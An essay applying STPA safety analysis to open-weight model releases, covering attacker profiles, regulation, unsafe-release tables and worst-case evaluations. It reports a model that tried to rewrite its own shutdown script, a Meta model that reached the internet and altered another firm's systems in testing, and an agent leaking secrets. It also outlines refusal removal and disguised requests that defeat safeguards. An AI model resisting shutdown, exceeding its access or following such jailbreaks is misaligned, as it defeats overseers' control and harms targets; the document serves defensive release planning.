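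MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the law can reach hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers. Enforcement would not stop everyone, but it would drive a banned model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore hosts, and sees cooperation with China as the remedy. The argument is strongest for the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware, so most people would have to rent it. The example model needs only a few data-centre chips, so more people could run it unobserved.

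A safety plan can rely on a platform to remove dangerous copies only if the platform has agreed to do so or is legally required to, and the developer has a way to tell it which copies are dangerous. If the team can neither meet a constraint before release nor find someone able and willing to take it on, the hazard remains, and the board should count it against publishing.

### Sorting the people who might reuse the model

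The team also needs to know who is likely to be at the bottom of the map. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (June 2026) rates potential attackers on six attributes. It includes worked profiles of a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a criminal group of five.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
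|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts for existing services | Makes technical breakthroughs | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available | Large, permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
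| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Calling both the researcher and the gang "moderately capable" would hide that they would want different help from the model. The researcher already understands the biology and would mainly want help with planning, while the gang would want knowledge of its targets that it lacks. A test designed for one could miss the danger from the other.

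The scores need some care because two teams could easily score the same person differently. Zhang, for example, describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots but gives a skill score of 2, which is meant for people who run their own copy of a model.

The taxonomy also leaves out intent, because it covers only people who want to cause harm. A release team has to add it, since a hospital's security staff and a criminal gang could have identical scores. For the invented coding model, the team might sort reusers like this:

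- The hospital's staff mean well, can run their own copy and have a reasonable budget. They need access (H4).
- A small firm means well and can fine-tune the model, but doesn't know that this may weaken its refusals. It needs information (H2).
- A lone fraudster means harm but has little skill or money, and depends on what others make available (H1).
- A state hacking unit means harm and has plenty of both. It may already have a comparable model, in which case the release adds little.

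The fraudster is more dangerous than a low skill score suggests. In the taxonomy, changing a model's weights requires a score of 4, which neither the fraudster nor either of Zhang's profiles has. But only one group has to remove the refusals and upload its copy. Someone else can then compress the copy to fit cheaper hardware, and a third person can put it behind a web page that anyone with a browser can use. If the first group spent $20,000 and 10,000 people used the result, the cost would be $2 per user (both figures are invented).

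Such copies already exist. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was accurate.

An altered copy gives its users a model that won't refuse them, but it doesn't give them a laboratory, money or patience. Webster makes a similar point about Claude Mythos, whose early discoveries also depended on Anthropic's security experts and computing power. So the team should assume the skill of the most capable person willing to share an altered copy when judging whether safeguards will survive, but use the user's own knowledge, money and time when judging what that user could do with it. The team will need to revise its estimate of what users could do regularly, because better models do more of the skilled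 work.

### Laws and reviews that bind the developer

The laws at the top of the map mostly require developers to document and disclose, and few rules give anyone outside the company the power to block a release.

| Rule | Main demands | Binding? | Covers open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and, for models with "systemic risk", testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes | Yes, with some documentation waived below the systemic-risk level |
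| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Yes | Yes, above a size threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers |
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Content control, intellectual property, user rights | Yes | Yes |
| US federal review (2026) | Early government access to the model | No | Reportedly not |

The thresholds matter for the example release. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. If the developer trained its 100 billion parameters on an invented 20 trillion tokens, that makes:

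6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so this model would face the AI Act's stricter duties if the developer offered it there. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶, so it would not apply. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

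The US review comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on how advanced their cyber abilities are. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

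*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models made by US companies are exempt. This is hard to confirm because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it remained unclear which models the framework covers.

MacCarthy argues against an exemption using the example of Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which could have exempted it from review even though more people would be able to run it. Review would be useful even if anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, because reviewers could measure what the model can do without them, which the board needs to know before publishing. MacCarthy instead answers the common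 objection that reviewing such safeguards is pointless by saying that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. That reply is weak because a company that hosts its model can notice the abuse and close the account.

Other US arrangements are also voluntary. CAISI has agreements with major developers to test models for national-security risks before release (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord could strengthen the link between a board and its teams, but only at the companies that signed.

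Governments can go further. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall wouldn't reach private copies. Webster has no doubt that China could stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider the risks of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. The US treasury secretary has said sanctions over Chinese open models are "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

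If the example developer is American, no federal official has to approve the release. The developer's board is the last controller that can refuse, and it loses that power over this model when the upload finishes.

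## Finding the release actions that would be unsafe

The hypothetical developer's board needs to know before the upload which decisions would be dangerous, and when. In the third step of STPA, the team identifies the circumstances in which each release action would lead to one of the five hazards. In the fourth step, the team works out why somebody might take such an action anyway.

"Release the model" is too broad to analyse as a single action. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, now requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for publishing its weights. The two can differ greatly in risk because people who download the weights get the model without the provider's guardrails. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40%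 of the time without those guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

### How to write an unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas give every unsafe control action five parts. Here is one from the example release, with invented figures:

*The release team publishes the safety-trained weights when an outsider can remove the refusals for under $10,000 and the altered model can break into hospital networks that existing open-weight models cannot. [H1]*

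- **Controller:** the release team
- **Type:** provided, meaning that somebody takes the action
- **Action:** publishing the safety-trained weights
- **Context:** everything after "when"
- **Linked hazard:** H1, in which people who intend serious harm can run the model without working safeguards before likely targets are ready

The context matters most, because an action that is unsafe in every context would never appear in the plan. The context has to describe the real state of the world. "The release team publishes the weights when it wrongly thinks the refusals will last" is a poor entry, because the mistaken belief is only one possible cause, and the team wants to prevent the action whatever the cause. "The release team publishes the weights, leading to a cyberattack" is also a poor entry, because it gives the outcome instead of the context, so nobody could check it before the release.

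STPA is a worst-case method, so an entry stays in the table even if a safeguard would probably prevent the harm. This rule is especially important for open weights. A team that deleted the entry above because the model refuses hacking requests would be relying on the refusals that the outsider has just removed.

There are four types of unsafe control action:

1. **Not provided:** nobody takes the action when it is needed.
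2. **Provided:** somebody takes the action when it is dangerous.
3. **Wrong time or order:** somebody takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong sequence.
4. **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the action goes on for the wrong length of time.

The fourth type applies only to actions that continue over time. A staged trial runs for weeks, so the developer can end it before hospitals have repaired their systems or keep it going long after they have finished. The type doesn't apply to an upload, which finishes within an afternoon. The file stays available afterwards without further action by the developer, and taking it down is a separate action.

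Some problems fit more than one type. "Offered the download for too long" and "withdrew the download too late" describe the same mistake, and Leveson and Thomas accept either. Carlucci and colleagues left the fourth column of their table empty for all seven control actions, but they still identified the case in which an AI agent has more permissions than its task requires. They listed it in the first column, as a failure to change the permissions.

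Leveson and Thomas reasonably call the four types "provably complete", but the proof doesn't cover contexts, which the team still has to think of.

### The table for the example release

The fictional developer has five possible release actions. It could publish the safety-trained weights, or the base model, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusals. It could publish fine-tuning tools, which make it easier for reusers to train the model further. It could give defenders early access through a hosted trial in which approved hospitals use the model to search their own networks for flaws. It could also withdraw a download it has already published. The figures in the table are illustrative.

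| Entry | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| **U1** | Not provided | The release team does not publish the safety-trained weights when tests show that they add no hacking ability to what people can already download. [H5] |
| **U2** | Not provided | The release team does not publish the safety-trained weights when criminals have stolen a copy and defenders have nothing comparable. [H4] |
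| **U3** | Provided | The release team publishes the safety-trained weights when an outsider can remove the refusals for under $10,000 and the altered model can break into hospital networks that existing open-weight models cannot. [H1] |
| **U4** | Too early | The release team publishes the safety-trained weights when hospitals are still repairing flaws that they found during early access. [H1] |
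| **U5** | Not provided | The release team does not publish the base model when outside researchers need it to check the developer's claims about safety training. [H5] |
| **U6** | Provided | The release team publishes the base model when the board approved the safety-trained weights only because their refusals are expensive to remove. [H1] |
| **U7** | Provided | The release team publishes the fine-tuning tools without a refusal test when training on ordinary business data weakens the refusals. [H2] |
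| **U8** | Not provided | The release team does not publish the fine-tuning tools when small firms would otherwise use unofficial tools that remove the refusals without warning. [H2] |
| **U9** | Not provided | The release team does not open early access when another developer will publish a model with similar hacking ability within a month and hospitals have nothing comparable. [H4] |
| **U10** | Provided | The release team opens early access to an applicant whose identity nobody has checked when the trial version answers hacking requests. [H1] |
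| **U11** | Too late | The release team opens early access two weeks before publishing the weights when hospitals need eight weeks to make repairs. [H1] |
| **U12** | Stopped too soon | The release team ends early access when hospitals have not yet used the model to check their repairs and the weights are about to come out. [H1] |
| **U13** | Applied too long | The release team keeps the model in early access when hospitals have finished their repairs and every test result is within the board's limits. [H5] |
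| **U14** | Not provided | The release team does not withdraw the download when researchers have confirmed that the model puts security holes in the code it writes. [H3] |
| **U15** | Provided | The release team withdraws the download when altered copies are still available elsewhere and users have no other source of the original. [H2] |
| **U16** | Too late | The release team withdraws the download three days after confirming a serious flaw when 1,000 people a day are downloading the file. [H3] |

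In seven of the 16 entries, the danger comes from holding something back or offering it late. For example, in July 2026 the hosting platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is only one case, and another open model might have worked. But the defenders needed a model they could run themselves, and they could not have waited for a developer to decide whether to release one. The case also suggests why a trial version for defenders might have to answer hacking requests, which makes the identity checks in U10 more important.

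The end of U3, about networks that existing open-weight models cannot break into, keeps U3 from contradicting U1. Without that condition, if a model were no better at hacking than those people can already download, and some hospital had a flaw it could exploit, both publishing and withholding the model would count as unsafe.

Some conflicts will remain even with better wording. Suppose criminals steal a copy of a model that can break into hospital computer systems. Publishing it would help other criminals (U3), but withholding it would leave defenders without it (U2). The team then has to look for a third action, such as giving every hospital early access that day. If the published model has a serious flaw, leaving the download up spreads the flaw (U14), but taking it down may send users to altered copies (U15). The developer can avoid both by replacing the file with a corrected version,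 if it has one ready.

The risk of releasing the base model is easy to overlook. A board might approve the safety-trained weights because removing their refusals would cost an attacker $200,000. If the release team also publishes the base model for researchers, the attacker can get a model without refusals for free.

### Why someone would take an unsafe action

In the last step, the team writes its loss scenarios. Newcomers sometimes get stuck here, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a formal structure for scenarios and a way to check them for gaps. Carlucci and colleagues present the approach as four questions. Applied to a release, they are roughly:

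1. Could the release team have the right information and still act unsafely? It might know that the refusals come off easily but publish because a competitor is about to launch.
2. Could its information be wrong, late or missing? The safety team might have tested only the original model, and no altered copies.
3. Could somebody carry out a sound decision wrongly? The board might approve only the safety-trained weights, and an engineer's script might upload a folder that also contains the base model.
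4. Could they carry out the decision correctly and still not get the result they wanted? The hosting platform might remove the file while people go on sharing their copies.

To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also have analysts consider how an adversary could cause each problem. To get early access, for example, a criminal might forge an application from a real hospital.

These questions can produce many scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help write about 250 for a control structure with only three controllers, then grouped them into 35 general patterns. They didn't rank the patterns because they had no records of how often such scenarios occur. A release team can at least begin with the actions nobody can undo, which are U3, U4 and U6.

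In U3, the release team publishes weights whose refusals an outsider can easily remove. Suppose it does this because it believes the refusals will last. The safety team has sent the model 2,000 harmful requests, and the model refused 1,980 (99%). That figure is accurate for the model as the developer built it, but the release team assumes it applies to every copy. After publication, somebody retrains a copy to answer everything and shares it. This is "surprisingly easy", according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

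Leveson and Thomas want analysts to continue the scenario until it explains why the information was inadequate, since they can't prevent the problem without knowing its cause. In this invented case, the safety team took its test plan from the developer's hosted products, whose users cannot change the weights. The plan had worked well for years, and the launch checklist required only a refusal rate above 95%. Carlucci and colleagues list this among their general patterns, as accurate feedback about something related to, but different from, what the decision-maker needs to know.

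Telling the release team to be more careful would do little good, because the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the refusals hold up after retraining. The team needs a measurement from people who have tried to remove the refusals from a copy of the model.

### When the result arrives after the launch date is set

In U4, the release team publishes the weights while hospitals are still making repairs. Suppose early access opens on 1 February, and hospitals soon find serious flaws in their networks. On 15 February the chief executive announces a release date of Monday 5 April. The hospitals expect to finish their repairs on 29 March, which seems to leave a week to spare. They then use the model to check the repairs, and on Friday 2 April they report that a third have failed.

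By then, cloud companies have reserved computers for the launch and journalists have their stories ready. The head of safety recommends a delay but cannot order one. The chief executive decides to go ahead and "monitor the situation closely", and the company releases the weights on Monday.

Mylius describes a similar decision inside an AI company, where a security team sees an AI agent trying to leak secrets but delays shutting it down because of pressure to finish important research. The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The company can still shut the agent down later. In the example release, however, closer monitoring would give the developer very little information about private copies, and it couldn't stop anyone from using them.

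Developers do announce release dates for weights in advance. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, one day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Only 11 days separated the two steps, so a two-week test that began on launch day would have finished after the weights were public. This doesn't show that Moonshot cut its testing short.

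Companies can also move dates. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But a company can probably postpone training more easily than a launch that customers are waiting for.

Late feedback, commercial pressure and lack of authority worked together to cause the April launch. Leveson and Thomas consider recording such causes as a list the most common mistake in writing scenarios, because a list hides how they combine. If the hospitals had reported a week earlier, the chief executive would still have been under pressure to keep to a date announced in February. If the head of safety had been able to stop the launch but the report had come on Tuesday, it would have been too late. To prevent the scenario, the developer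 has to get the report before setting the date, and give somebody the power to cancel.

### Sound decisions that go wrong

Some hazards arise even when everyone decides correctly. Suppose the release team learns of a serious flaw on a Friday evening and immediately asks the hosting platform to withdraw the download. The platform's staff don't see the message until Monday, when they remove the main file but miss a compressed version on another page. By then, several companies have set up systems that automatically copy every new model to their own servers. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same pattern inside an AI company, where automated systems have already picked up a harmful output by the time somebody intervenes.

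Uploads can go wrong even when the board has the right information and makes a sensible decision, as in the case of the carelessly written script. Better tests and a more cautious board would not have helped there. Somebody needs to compare the files on the download page with the files the board approved before anyone outside the company can see the page.

### Turning the scenarios into requirements

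The team can get a first set of rules by inverting each unsafe action in the table. U4, for example, becomes "the release team must not publish the safety-trained weights while hospitals are still repairing flaws they found during early access". This rule doesn't specify who will check on the hospitals or how. The loss scenarios help the team decide this.

Carlucci and colleagues write constraints at three levels: prevent the hazard, detect and correct it if it happens, and repair the damage if it causes a loss. For an AI agent running on a company's own computers, the second level might mean reducing the agent's permissions, and the third might mean halting it and undoing its changes. Once the weights are public, the developer can do very little at the second and third levels, so most of its requirements must be checkable before release.

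| Requirement | Entries | Owner | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists try to remove the refusals from a copy, and the board sees the result next to the score for the original | U3, U6 | Head of safety | Test report giving the specialists' skills, budget and time |
| Nobody announces a date for the weights until hospitals have checked their repairs | U4, U11, U12 | Chief executive | Hospitals' reports, dated before the announcement |
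| The head of safety can stop the upload without anyone else's agreement | U3, U4 | Board chair | Signed authority, and a rehearsal in which the head of safety stops a dummy upload |
| The download page contains only files that the board approved | U6 | Release engineer | A second person's comparison of the files, made while the page is still private |
| The fine-tuning tools test the refusals after each training run and show the result | U7, U8 | Head of developer tools | Trial by three outside firms |
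| Staff confirm each early-access application by telephoning the organisation on a number they looked up themselves | U10 | Head of early access | Call records, and a forged application that staff rejected |
| The hosting platform can replace a flawed file within 24 hours, including at weekends | U14, U15, U16 | Release manager | Timed drill with a dummy file on a Saturday |
| If the board withholds anything, it records what would change its mind and when it will look again | U1, U2, U5, U9, U13 | Board secretary | Dated minutes |

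Each requirement has one owner because a shared duty is easy to neglect. One pattern that Carlucci and colleagues list is a controller who pays less attention because somebody else seems responsible. They also noticed that companies' published safety policies name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who can cut it back. The third requirement in the table is meant to correct this imbalance for the example release.

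The evidence has to come from a test that could fail, such as a rehearsal or a drill held on a Saturday. The statement "The safety team has considered fine-tuning" is not enough, because it will always be true by launch day.

DeepSeek's policy has some of these features, including an owner for the decision and a written record. According to Liu, before publishing any model, the company tests it without the safeguards of its hosted service. If the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in an area of risk, a committee of at least seven people must approve publishing the weights. If it matches the best closed models, the company must also record that the remaining risk is well below its limits.

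Liu adds that we don't yet know whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The committee includes people from the product and operations teams, who will know things the safety staff don't but may also want the launch to go ahead. A committee is also harder to hold responsible than one person, so it would be sensible to name a member who must sign off on each piece of evidence.

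### How the table goes wrong

The most common fault is probably a vague context. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of an expert analysis of a car's automatic emergency brakes. One entry, "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard", is true of every car and gives an engineer nothing to test. In a second expert table, for an electricity system, three of the six entries have no linked hazard. Leveson and Thomas treat a missing link as a sign that the team may have overlooked a hazard. Qi and colleagues judged ChatGPT's attempts at the same task against both tables, so ChatGPT could have matched parts of them by being equally vague.

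Analyses of AI have the same problem. In one sample entry, Hong and colleagues warn against "upgrading the model without thorough analysis or confirmation", which could make operations unstable. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether an analysis was thorough. The equivalent for a weight release would be "the team publishes the weights prematurely". To make it testable, the team has to decide what it is waiting for, such as the hospitals' reports, and put that in the entry. If the team doesn't know the right number yet, it can write "to be decided", as Leveson and Thomas do in their aircraft examples, as long as somebody fills in the number before the test results arrive.

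A team can also easily put a cause in the wrong part of the analysis. In one entry from Mylius, a program instructs an AI agent to erase its memory, but the erasure fails. The entry is under "not provided", although the program did give the instruction. By the handbook's rules, it belongs among the loss scenarios, as a sound action carried out badly. The mistake is minor if the team finds the problem anyway, but it can lead people to fix the wrong thing. For example, if the release team asks for a withdrawal and the platform misses the message, training the release team to ask sooner won't help much.

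A more serious fault is to list only "provided" actions, which people do naturally because they picture an accident as something somebody did. In the example, the team would have found only five of its 16 entries, and four of those five are reasons not to offer something. The board would have concluded that every delay was safe and missed the failure to withdraw a flawed download. An advocate of openness could make the opposite mistake by listing only the harms of withholding. To guard against both mistakes, the team can consider all four types for each action and write a reason for any it leaves blank.

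Some analyses leave out the choice between releasing and withholding a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* explicitly sets aside whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems, and considers how to control such systems if they exist. That is reasonable for people who already have to operate one. But a developer that used the same approach unchanged to decide whether to release a model would be assuming from the start that it should.

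The worst mistake is to complete the table after deciding whether to release. Leveson and Thomas warn that when safety work comes at the end of a project, engineers often find design flaws too late to fix them, and instead put their effort into arguing that the flaws don't need fixing. With a weight release, this might mean adjusting a context until the model falls just outside it. For example, if a test shows that removing the refusals costs $8,000, somebody may lower the $10,000 limit in U3 to $5,000 and claim that this was the intended limit all along.

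The board can make this harder by recording the limits before testing starts and keeping every dated version of the table. It can also ask the team which entries changed the release plan. A careful team might occasionally have none, but it should be able to name something it was prepared to change and the test result that would have led it to do so.

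## Testing the weights under worst-case modification

In the invented example, the safety team reported that the model refused 99% of harmful requests. That figure applies only to the weights they tested. Anyone who downloads the weights can modify them, so the team has to test the range of models that other people could make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed its evaluation can have descendants that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for testing those before people use them. Under Tse and colleagues' release rule, a developer should therefore publish in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and altered copies, including copies trained to do harm.

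A worst-case evaluation measures what a capable adversary could get from the weights after modifying them. The range also includes changes made by well-meaning people. For the example coding model, it might look like this:

| Version | Who might make it | What the team needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The released model, without the hosted service's filters | Anyone who downloads it | How often it refuses, and how well it can hack |
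| A copy fine-tuned on ordinary business data | A small firm | Whether the refusals have weakened |
| A compressed copy | Someone with cheap hardware | Whether the refusals have weakened |
| A copy without refusals | Someone who shares "uncensored" models | How much hacking ability the refusals concealed |
| A copy without refusals and with extra training in hacking | A well-funded criminal group | The most hacking ability that the group's budget can buy |

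Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also damage its safeguards. The third row of the table is therefore easy to forget.

### How to run the test

The work has four steps:

1. Choose the harms to test for and the budgets of the attackers to imitate.
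2. Test the model without the filters of the developer's hosted service.
3. Modify the model as those attackers would, and test it again.
4. Treat the best existing open-weight models in the same way, and compare.

The team takes the harms to test for from its list of hazards. For H1, it would test whether the model can break into simulated hospital networks. The budgets should match what people who might reuse the model could spend, as well as the board's limits. In the example, the team could choose $1,000 for a hobbyist who shares altered copies, $10,000 to match the limit in U3, and $1 million for a well-funded group.

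Stating budgets in money and staff time helps. Researchers often report how many training steps a safeguard survives, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a board that hears "the refusals survived 2,000 steps" could overestimate the protection. The attacker also needs suitable training data, but it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

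In the third step, the testers have two aims. They remove the refusals, and they try to make the model better at the harmful task. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer software for measuring how much dangerous ability the refusals concealed. Their measure for biology multiplies two shares:

effective dangerous capability = share of hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered

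In an invented example, a model gets 70% of the questions right and answers 2% of harmful requests, so its score is the product, 0.014. Removing the refusals raises the share of harmful requests it answers to 95% and lowers its accuracy to 68%. The altered copy scores 0.646, and the safety gap is the difference, 0.632. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widened with size, probably because larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for last year's smaller model holds for a larger one.

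The fourth step matters because a modified new model will usually outperform an unmodified old one. If the team removes the refusals from its own model but leaves them in the rival's, it will overstate the marginal risk.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model reported to have undergone such a test before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with expert staff, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version without refusals and others with extra training in biology or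 hacking.

The refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. On a biology test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%, and the altered model scored higher. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a team that tested only that version would have missed what the altered model could do.

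Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below its "High" level in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

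For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice did little to fix.

This part of the study quickly became outdated, as the later hacking results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show. A model without those general weaknesses might gain much more from specialist training, so a developer in late 2026 shouldn't assume that such training adds little.

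OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't modify the rival open-weight models. They probably underestimated the rivals and therefore overstated what gpt-oss added. This error was a cautious one for a company that went on to release its model. But it could lead another developer to withhold a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, which is U1 in the example team's table.

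### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR listed eight in its table. Some changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on it.

METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see the scores but can't check them against the thresholds. A board that records its thresholds before testing should therefore show them to at least one reviewer outside the company.

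For the review, OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text and removed one reference at the company's request. METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than its imagined attacker, a gap that is especially relevant to open weights. METR gives the example of a well-meaning biology start-up, with more money than that attacker, that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the result. Someone with very little money could then download a more dangerous model than any that OpenAI had tried to make.

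### Testing DeepSeek's models without the filters

Testing a model without filters costs much less than retraining it, and a bad result can settle part of the release question early. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a May 2026 report for the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct harmful request. When the researchers disguised the requests in three different ways, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. It also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

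The three methods took an attacker between 15 and 150 minutes. One was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, not the weights, so someone with a copy of the weights could get at least as much. Their result also means that a board's $10,000 limit has to refer to the cheapest route past the refusals. If specialists report that retraining away the refusals costs $50,000, but a disguised request gets past them for free, U3 still applies.

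DeepSeek later commissioned a broader assessment of a newer version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in five areas: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings.

The shutdown figures that ChinaTechNews repeated, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, come from this assessment. Other tests also showed that the model's safety depended on guardrails. When attackers adapted their requests to get past the safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, most in biology.

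Concordia AI also found that the model was less capable of causing serious harm than the best open-weight models in all five areas. That is encouraging, but the testers used the model through an interface and couldn't change its weights, so the finding applies only to the model as DeepSeek built it. To learn whether it also holds for altered copies, someone would have to retrain and retest both this model and its rivals.

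### Whether safeguards can survive tampering

Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method called TAR, in which a developer trains a model against simulated attacks so that real attacks will fail. The paper presents TAR as the first method to withstand the demanding tests it considered.

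Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Casper and colleagues cite it among papers showing that a safeguard can hold against one attack but fail against another, that results depend on how the attacker sets up training, and that the most resistant methods tend to damage a model's general knowledge.

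Casper and colleagues also note that the inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while in other teams' tests the best safeguards last for only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because a step usually uses several examples. At eight examples a step, 500 steps would use 4,000 examples, which is still a small job for anyone who can retrain a model.

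Later work has given little reason for more confidence. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, show how a safeguard can seem to succeed by ruining the model. They attacked 11 small models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps, because a before-and-after test would treat a safeguard that lasts 400 steps the same as one that fails at step 50. At each check they calculated:

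tamper resistance = share of hazardous biology questions answered wrongly × share of ordinary questions answered correctly

A Llama model with TAR came last of the 11. It got about 92% of the hazardous questions wrong over the attack, but only 14% of the ordinary questions right. Random guessing on questions with four options would get 75% wrong and 25% right. The model did worse than guessing on the ordinary questions, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

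The best of the three safeguards that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested scored 0.321, against 0.316 for a similar Llama model with no special protection. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, which gives a margin of about plus or minus ten percentage points on a score near 50%, so a developer can learn almost nothing from that difference.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

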